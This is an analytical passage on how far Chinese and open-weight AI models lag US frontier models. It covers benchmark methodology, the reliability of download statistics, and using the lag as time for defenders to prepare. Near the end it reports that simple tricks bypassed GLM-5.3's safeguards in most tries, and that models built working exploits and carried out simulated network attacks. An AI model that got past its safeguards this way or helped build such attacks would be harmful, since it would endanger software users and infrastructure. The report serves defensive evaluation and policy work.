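GPT-5.4 mini's scores make memorisation a less convincing explanation. It scored 73% on SWE-Bench and 41% on PortBench, almost the same drop as V4 Pro's. Either both models benefited from leaked answers to a similar degree, or PortBench is a harder test that separates strong models from middling ones. The large gap in cybersecurity also counts against memorisation, since CAISI built that test from challenges that were already public. A real weakness in long, unfamiliar tasks explains the scores at least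 as well as memorisation does.

### GLM-5.2 and the apparent narrowing

Eleven weeks after its V4 Pro report, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had released in June 2026. CAISI found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about equal in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. Zhipu had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of two months or less. As with DeepSeek, the developer's estimate was more favorable than CAISI's. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

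A little of the apparent drop in the Chinese lag from eight months to six may be real, but a good part of it could come from changes to the tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the July scores included a new cybersecurity test and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro also got very similar results on the eight tests for which CAISI listed scores for both. They differed by more than about two points only on CTF-Archive, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%.

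### Why a 3% gap can also be a gap of months

In October 2026 China Daily put the performance gap at around 3%. A percentage like this depends on where the makers of the capability scale chose to start it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also combines many benchmarks into one score. Its index sets GPT-5 at 150 and puts GPT-5.5 at about 158, a gap of 5%. On CAISI's scale, the gap between the same two models is 37% if GPT-5 gets the same 800 points as V4 Pro. OpenAI released the models eight and a half months apart. Of these three measures of the same difference, only the number of months doesn't depend on the scale.

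Some leaderboards instead rank models by which of two answers people prefer. If the leader has 1,500 points and its rival 1,455, the gap is 45 points, or 3%. On the usual scale for such rankings, users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. If the top score rises nine points a month, the rival is five months behind. The lag in months is the gap divided by the rate of progress, so the same 3% gap is a longer lag when progress is slower.

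Epoch AI, which is outside the government, estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This seems to be good evidence for CAISI's estimate of eight months. But Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, the same months in which CAISI found a gap of eight. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch AI's comparison is close to one between China and the US.

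Part of the disagreement may come from how the two organisations count. CAISI counts from the release of the American model that the Chinese one matches. Epoch counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one. These dates can be months apart if American models don't improve for a while. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored just above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no American model clearly beat it on the index until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. On that index, Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months behind by CAISI's method and five months behind by Epoch's.

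CAISI's rule is better for finding how long ago someone could first have used such a model, and Epoch's for finding how long the leader has had a stronger one. The rules can't explain the whole difference, because CAISI's trend lines, which smooth out the standstills, were also about eight months apart.

The choice of index can matter more than the counting rule. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, was about a month and a half behind on a popular commercial index and about five months behind on Epoch's.

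### Testing conditions

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and still get different scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, it used the developer's recommended prompt, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 was within about two percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, so testing it without the prompt would have shown a clear American lead instead of a near tie.

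CAISI guards against such mistakes by using developers' recommended settings and checking that it can reproduce some of their published results. For instance, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. Matching that score rules out a badly installed model, but a multiple-choice test is less informative about long tasks in which the model has to use tools.

For those tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple software for taking actions and the same limit on tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write. The limit was one million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive and half a million on SWE-Bench, with text that the model only read counting for less. Equal limits are probably fair for comparing models, but a model that works slowly may run out of tokens before it finishes, whereas a well-funded intelligence agency would let it continue past a million. A model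 designed around its developer's own tools may also do worse with CAISI's. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons like these.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because CAISI ran the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment on versions of the American models without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests. This is the right choice for comparing what the models can do, and so what two states could do with them, but it overstates the advantage that an ordinary customer gets from an American model. In a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored around 40% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, but a criminal with a normal subscription to either American model would have been subject to the filters. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten such tasks on which CAISI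 checked for refusals.

Finally, evaluators compare models when they become available, but companies have them earlier. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers also use their models before release, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lead. scaling01 suspects that American companies wait longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, and guesses that this adds about a month, though nobody outside the companies can check.

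### Criticisms of CAISI's method

The most obvious objection is that CAISI, a US government body, chose the tests on which US models did well. CAISI says it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance. That rules out picking tests by their results, but CAISI already had results from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Its December 2025 evaluation had found that this model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved only 40% of the tasks on a cybersecurity test where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Anyone designing a suite after that could guess which domains would show a large American lead.

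Cybersecurity and long software tasks are still worth including because they matter more for national security than school mathematics competitions, and the mathematics tests have become too easy to measure a gap. CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese developers, including that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. The secrecy of PortBench is a bigger concern, because DeepSeek cannot rerun the test and dispute the result. CAISI has promised a detailed description of the test and a fuller account of its method.

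Jiang, Kwon and colleagues note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) that the standard tools for item response theory were built for human exams, in which many people answer fairly few questions. In AI evaluation, few models answer many questions, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. CAISI had 35 models, and two of its benchmarks alone contain more than 750 tasks. Those tasks are also not all independent. The 489 in SWE-Bench come from only 12 software projects, so a model that knows one project well can gain on many tasks at once. If the calculation ignores this, the margin of 28 points is too narrow.

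CAISI also chose the simplest version of the method, which assumes that every task is equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. That assumption is doubtful for tasks with leaked answers or wrong answer keys. Epoch's index instead estimates how sharply each benchmark's scores respond to ability. CAISI reasonably defends its version as simple and good at predicting results, but no version with a single ability score can represent a model that is level with the frontier in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity. CAISI partly acknowledged this limitation in July, when it fitted a separate score for cybersecurity and got a lag almost two months shorter than the overall one.

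### The nine months of late 2026

By late November 2026, reports were again describing a widening gap. The "up to nine months" in Ahmed's November 27 headline is a projection of how far Chinese models may fall behind, so it isn't directly comparable with the measurements from May and July. It also falls within the wide range of three to 12 months that CNAS gave earlier that year, in a report that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

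The evidence for a widening gap comes from actual and expected delays in Chinese model releases. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

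Delays lengthen the lag even if the eventual models are just as good. Suppose a new Chinese model is five months behind on the day of its release, and no other Chinese company has a better one. If the next model comes six months later, the lag will have grown to 11 months by then, and if it comes a year later, to 17 months. CAISI compares models at about the time of their release, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's average includes the time between releases, so it would reflect a slower release schedule first.

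The delays also suggest that the lag partly depends on what American companies do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know whether American developers could slow down for safety without being overtaken. A single measurement of the lag can't show how large the derived part is. If it is large, Chinese progress would also slow once there were no better American models to learn from, and an eight-month lead might take much longer than eight months to disappear. The lead could be gone in about eight months if the derived part is small.

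## Reading download and usage figures

A lag in months compares the best models each country can build, but it doesn't measure how many people use them. A model can't harm or enrich anyone unless someone runs it. Analysts who want to show that use is spreading usually cite downloads from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share open-weight models. The site counted about two billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models alone in the first seven months of 2026, but nobody knows how many people that represents.

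### What counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. Some hold the parameters and can be enormous, while others are short text files with settings. Because a model often has many files, the site measures downloads by counting every request for just one of them, by default a settings file called config.json, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The count includes requests that return only a description of the file, such as its size. A program that checks every morning whether a model has changed can therefore add a download each day without fetching the model again.

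Automation inflates download counts because many software projects run tests whenever someone changes the code, and a test may begin by fetching a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automatic tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone used for anything else. People can also raise the count on purpose. Software Mansion's *Function*, a page of programming documentation, describes a command that adds to the counter when an app fetches one of the company's own models. This may be honest, but a dishonest publisher could send the same requests without fetching anything.

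Other practices make the download count understate how many people use a model. A bank can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and let 20,000 employees use it. Cloud companies can do the same for all their customers. The count also excludes downloads from other websites, including Alibaba's ModelScope.

These errors make small models look more widely used, relative to large ones, than they are. Small models take little compute to run and are convenient for testing, so automated downloads inflate their numbers most. Large models are more likely to reach people through a company that downloaded them once. Counting more downloads doesn't remove this bias.

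### Six small models against six organisations

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count of open language models. It tracks about 1,500 models that generate text, leaving out image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare documents. It counts 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for Chinese models by March 2026, 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025.

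Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its maker is headquartered. The 1.15 billion figure therefore counts downloads of Chinese models by anyone, including people in China. Hugging Face (2026) reports that developers in the region that produced a model typically use it most, so a large part of the Chinese total may come from users outside the United States and Europe.

Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the download data up to July 2025, using a rule based on the normal spread of a model's daily counts, but left the later data unfiltered. The Chinese lead grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, so about 95% of it comes from unfiltered data. Lambert and Brand also report over 3 billion downloads in all for their 1,500 models, but the three regional totals add up to only 2.04 billion. If the filter explains the difference, it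 removed almost a billion downloads, mostly from years when European and then American models led.

The filter can't explain the whole Chinese lead, because the lead also appears in the unfiltered monthly figures. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads. Eight other major developers, including Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, had 71.2 million combined, counted the same way.

Much of Qwen's total comes from very small models. In that month, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times, slightly more than all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax combined (32.8 million).

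Download counts don't show whether the six small models have as many users as the six organisations, because automated requests also count as downloads. Suppose a busy software project runs its tests 200 times a day and requests one of the small models each time. It will add 5,600 downloads in February. About 2,900 such projects would account for half of the 32.9 million, even if nobody read an answer. Meanwhile, a company that serves OpenAI's largest open model to its whole staff may have added one download, perhaps in an earlier month. The project and the company are invented, and the published count is also consistent with a much smaller share of automated requests.

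The comparison does show that developers use small Qwen models by default when they build or test something. This matters for Alibaba's influence, but it is weak evidence about misuse, because models of this size are far below the frontier. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's August 2026 report, says that among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters received 83% of all-time downloads. Those with over 100 billion, where a criminal would look for help with a difficult cyberattack, received 1%.

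### Adjusting for size

Lambert and Brand propose a measure that compares a model only with others of similar size and the same age. They sort models into seven size classes and check them at fixed ages, from a week to a year after release. The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) is

RAM = D / C₁₀,

where D is the model's cumulative downloads at that age and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure, at the same age, among popular models in its class. They chose the tenth-highest figure because one runaway success can distort an average.

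For example, Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest figure in its class was about 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, scored 20 after 180 days, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models are relatively popular for their size.

That conclusion seems to rest mostly on gpt-oss-120b and one Nvidia model. Zhipu's GLM-5 also scored 20 after 30 days. The competition for gpt-oss-120b was weak. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, while the runner-up in its class, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million. RAM is an improvement because it removes the advantage that small models have, but it still counts a download by a test script as much as one by a person.

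### CAISI's adoption figures

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, to almost eleven times the earlier number. DeepSeek was little known before it released R1 that January, so it started from a low base, where even a moderate number of new downloads produces a large percentage increase. A company that goes from 2 million downloads to 22 million grows by 1,000% and adds 20 million, while one that goes from 200 million to 250 million grows by only 25% but adds 50 million.

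Cumulative totals exaggerate growth further. A model that gets a steady million downloads a month has 1 million after the first month and 11 million ten months later. Its total has risen by 1,000%, although interest in it hasn't changed. An analyst who sees such a percentage should ask which two numbers it compares and whether they are monthly or cumulative.

The rise in DeepSeek's downloads made it a mid-sized supplier of open models, still well behind the leaders in total. Lambert and Brand put it at 128 million cumulative downloads in January 2026, just ahead of Mistral. In March 2026, Meta's Llama models had 476 million and Qwen had 942 million.

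In its next evaluation of a Chinese model, in December 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but found much weaker adoption. A month after release, people had downloaded it only 10% as much as DeepSeek R1 at the same point, and less than 5% as much as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Its scores were therefore a poor guide to how widely people used it.

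The comparison is a little unfair to Kimi, because R1 is the most downloaded of all very large models and gpt-oss comes in smaller versions that many more people can run. On Lambert and Brand's measure, Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 1, a respectable result that puts it about level with the tenth most popular model of its size. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, rose from 1.6 after a week to almost 10 after 90 days. Low downloads also don't prove low use, because customers who pay Moonshot to run the model don't download it.

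### Why China's share is 17%, 44% or 56%

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to clean the data more thoroughly. They counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software accounts for many of them. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%.

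Unaffiliated individuals had the largest share, at 33.8%, and international or online groups had another 23.8%. Many of these uploaders publish altered copies of other developers' models. For instance, someone might compress one of Alibaba's Qwen models to fit on a laptop and upload it under their own name. The 17.1% does not include downloads of that copy.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites the same study for much higher download shares, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. The 44.2% corresponds to 2.7 billion downloads, but Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion for all models worldwide, so the higher figures must come from another count. The likely source is a public dashboard that accompanies the study and uses Hugging Face's published numbers, which include repeated downloads by the same user. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used that dashboard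 and found a Chinese share of over 45%. Crediting copies to the original developer could also explain part of the difference.

China's share is even larger in Lambert and Brand's totals, about 56%, because they cover only text-generating models from established organisations. So China leads the United States by one percentage point on the strictest count, and by more than 20 on a count that leaves out much of the website.

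The right choice depends on the question. If the concern is slanted answers, credit should go to whoever trained the original model, since a compressed copy will usually inherit its slant. If the concern is tampered files, the uploader matters as well. None of the figures measures economic power, because the downloads are free. The December 2025 version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* referred to a "fundamental rebalancing of economic power", but the abstract of a later version uses the more accurate phrase "download-based concentration dynamics".

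### Alibaba's three billion

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face's report, published around the same time, counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of the year, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* concluded that Qwen was ahead, but by less than Alibaba claimed.

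The two numbers may cover different periods. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the 3 billion downloads came within six months. But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, China's official trade promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope.

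Judging by Lambert and Brand's data, Alibaba's 3 billion is probably a fair all-time total that some readers took for half a year's growth. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million Qwen downloads up to the end of February 2026, including 154 million in February. January's total was probably between December's 88 million and February's 154 million, which leaves roughly 650 to 700 million from before 2026. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for 2026 gives about 2.7 billion on that site alone. This is rough, because the two counts use different lists of models. But a cumulative total of 3 billion would require only about 300 million downloads from elsewhere, while a six-month total of 3 billion would require at least a billion.

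A similar dispute about derivatives, which are models made by modifying another model, is at least partly due to differing definitions. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives for Qwen, and Hugging Face counted 151,448. In March 2026 Hugging Face had given two figures, 113,000 for the Qwen family and more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag.

Qwen has about five times as many downloads as Google by Hugging Face's count, so none of this changes its first-place rank. It does matter for estimating users or growth from the total.

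### Do the other indicators agree?

Lambert and Brand acknowledge that downloads are not the same as active use, but they argue that the other available indicators show the same trends. This is a reasonable argument, provided that the indicators have different faults.

Derivatives are harder to produce by accident, since somebody has to modify a model and upload the result. By February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models. According to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. Such a steady rate suggests that developers build on Qwen habitually rather than out of brief curiosity after each launch.

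A derivative can be anything from a serious product to a quick experiment. The table *hf derivatives monthly* on Hugging Face lists 134,553 derivatives for Qwen and 74,703 for Google. About 94,000 of Qwen's are adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model without replacing it. Among fully fine-tuned models, which somebody has trained further, Google leads by 32,433 to 28,908. The ranking therefore depends on what counts as a derivative. Google's lead in this category doesn't show that it is winning, because its figure may include adaptations of much older models. Most uploads also have very few users. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

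Derivatives also complicate the labels "American" and "Chinese". Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified or converted Chinese models. A firm that avoids Chinese suppliers could be running a Chinese model under an American name.

OpenRouter, an online marketplace through which developers send requests to many models, counts the tokens that models process, which comes closer to measuring use. Among the ten most used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% in late 2024 to 72.7% in January 2026. This is strong evidence of a change among OpenRouter's customers, but the data exclude closed models such as GPT-5. If open models handled, say, a quarter of the marketplace's tokens, a 72.7% share of open-model use would be about 18% of the total. Longpre and colleagues considered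 using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, because its customers are a limited group and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A program that works through a large body of code overnight can use more tokens than hundreds of office workers asking questions.

The indicators agree about countries but not about companies. Qwen dominates downloads, while DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi had the largest token shares in January 2026, at 31% and 27%. Xiaomi had released its model only the month before and had no comparable presence in the download figures. Meta was second in cumulative downloads, yet its models had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. The agreement about countries is good evidence that Chinese open models have displaced American open models among developers. It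 can't show whether they have displaced closed American models, which none of these indicators includes.

Surveys could fill that gap by asking firms which models they use and for what, but people often don't know. An employee who uses a customer-service tool may never learn which model it runs on, and the tool's supplier can switch models without telling anyone. Data on where users live would be just as valuable, because a million downloads in Shanghai and a million in Chicago have different implications for American security. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but these are a poor substitute for usage data because an account doesn't reveal which models a company runs, if any.

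### From downloads to exposure

Someone is exposed to a model if its faults or its supplier's decisions could affect them. The download count has little to do with this exposure, as four invented cases show.

| Case | Downloads counted in a month | Where the user's data go | What a bad answer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software project tests its code on a small Qwen model 200 times a day | About 6,000 | Nowhere | Make a test fail |
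| An insurer runs a Qwen model on its own servers to sort customers' emails | 1 at most | The insurer's own servers | Send an email to the wrong department |
| A student uses DeepSeek's app | 0 | DeepSeek's servers in China | Mislead the student |
| A bank's programmers use a coding agent, and an American cloud company runs the Chinese model behind it | 0 or 1 | The cloud company's servers | Put a security flaw into the bank's software |

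The software project has by far the most downloads but almost nothing at stake, and the bank, which has the most to lose, may not appear in the figures at all.

To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to find out who runs the model and on whose servers. These facts determine who can see the data and who could change the model or switch it off.

The analyst also needs to know what the model can access and what people use it for. A model that only reads text and returns a label can do only limited damage, even if it is easy to manipulate. The same model could do more damage if it had a password to the bank's code and permission to change it. The risk is smaller if a programmer checks every change before it takes effect.

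Hugging Face can't supply most of this information, and neither can the people who publish the models. In the forum thread *Analytics for model downloads*, James asked how he could find out who was using his team's model. It had a million downloads, but when people asked how it was being used, he had "no way of answering". The bank can find out more, because it can ask the supplier of its coding agent which model the agent runs and where, and can check for itself which passwords the agent holds.

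## Treating the lag as time to prepare

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so defenders have to prepare for its misuse before then. A lag of some months helps, because the best closed models show roughly what everybody will be able to download later. How much it helps depends on what defenders can finish in that time.

### Why restrictions wear out

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for using the lag to prepare. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' parameters against theft and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or create a biological weapon, that some people will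 try, and that society isn't ready, but she denies that permanent restriction can work.

Her argument depends on distinguishing two policy targets. A frontier target concerns whichever models are best at the time. Training them takes a huge and growing amount of computing power, so a government can keep track of the few organisations able to do it. A fixed-capability target concerns one ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Once somebody has achieved an ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Often, within a couple of years, a gaming chip can do what once needed a world-class computing cluster.

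Preventing misuse means restricting access to fixed abilities. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier and widely available models as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can make this period end later by modestly delaying open releases, which she supports. They can also make it start earlier by improving forecasts, so that defenders can begin work before the ability exists. Toner thought the buffer for biological weapons had already begun when she wrote, since OpenAI had described its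 models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already described the kind of work that should be done during the buffer. It traces harm along a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy tries to change what developers build or who gets it. Adaptation reduces the damage later in the chain without changing either. If criminals use AI to write personalised phishing emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), limit who can open sensitive files (defence) and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief learns less (remedy). These measures work whichever model wrote the emails, so they remain useful as models spread, and Toner adds a deadline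 for putting them in place.

### The falling cost of a capability

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the RAND research institute, makes a similar argument with an economic model. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the government has to stop more of them. The controls can therefore fail even if the policy stays the same.

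In an example with invented numbers, a dangerous capability costs $100 million to acquire when it first appears, and the cost halves every six months.

| Who wants it | How many | Worth to each | Worth acquiring after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | 2 | $200 million | 0 months |
| Large criminal groups | 10 | $10 million | 20 months |
| Small gangs | 200 | $2 million | 34 months |
| Individuals | 5,000 | $100,000 | 60 months |

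Suppose it costs $1 million a year to watch and block each actor, and the government can spend $50 million a year. It can easily afford to cover the first 12. When the gangs join them in month 34, the bill rises to $212 million and the controls fail. Export controls that double the cost of acquisition would keep the gangs out for another six months, and doubling that cost again would add only six more. If the government instead cut the cost of watching and blocking each actor to $200,000, the bill in month 34 would be about $42 million, and the controls would last until month 60.

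This matches Sytsma's advice. Measures that raise the cost of a capability gain limited time, and a government can extend it by choosing enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. He would use that time to control whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with the model, since those things may stay scarce after the model is widely available. For a biological weapon they might include synthetic DNA, and Toner suggests screening orders for it. It is harder to think of a scarce ingredient for a cyberattack. The attacker mainly needs a computer and a target with flawed software, so the best defence is often to fix the flaw.

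An open-weight release interrupts the smooth decline in a capability's cost. The cost drops immediately from that of training a model to that of running one. For anyone worried about gangs and individuals, the release date is the date that matters, and the lag helps estimate it.

### How much warning open-weight models have given

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two models it thought most likely to lead the open-weight field when they came out.

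The main evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight suit experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

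UK AISI also ran longer simulated attacks. One, called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for hacking.

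UK AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those it had tested internally through most of 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on the long attack. CAISI's similar result for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity supports the four-month figure for the best open model.

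The open models were also cheaper to run.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 |
| One long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4 Pro: $1.19 |

For the price of one long attack with Opus, someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts would help if V4 Pro's failures were partly bad luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step. This estimate uses the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so real costs may differ.

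UK AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The study covers only hacking, not dangerous abilities in other areas such as biology. It also did not predict when open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen.

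### Comparing the window with the work

A window is long enough if defenders can finish the slowest necessary job before the window closes. To deal with a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm it is real and write a fix (a patch). Then everyone who runs the software has to install it.

By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the maker is quicker. If the maker takes almost the full 90 days, users have until about day 135 (four and a half months) to install the patch. That is longer than a four-month window but well within a seven-month one. These are the times the industry allows, and actual times may differ.

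Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out the flaws that nobody had yet patched, which are likely to be the slow ones. Anthropic gives no measured time for installation, which may well take longest. A hospital can't always install a patch on the day it arrives, because a faulty patch can break systems the hospital depends on. Ee and Kraprayoon's *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) cites the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

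The time to fix any single flaw may run out well before an open model catches up, because an attacker may find the same flaw first, perhaps with a different model. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic says it is seeing more such rediscoveries and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45. It will agree separate timetables for repairs that can't be made that fast, including those to critical infrastructure and to technical standards that many products share.

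Biological defences take much longer. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, yet Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Producing and giving the doses took many more months. Toner's list of biological defences includes a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have pursued for decades, as well as quicker measures such as stockpiling protective equipment. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag in hacking, new vaccines won't be ready unless work on them begins on the basis of a forecast, well before a frontier model shows the ability.

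### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the fullest trial so far of using the lag as a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had anything comparable.

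The window lasted less than five months. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which later alarmed the House committees, on August 14. It held back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), then released them under a permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. In Anthropic's trials, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

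Defenders may have longer to prepare for complicated attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

Going by past lags, the wait would have been much longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. A forecaster who added the usual open-weight lag of four to seven months might have expected an open equivalent after 11 to 14 months. Defenders who had planned on that would have been halfway through their preparations when one arrived.

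Finding flaws was the easy part. The partners found more than 10,000 serious ones within about six weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

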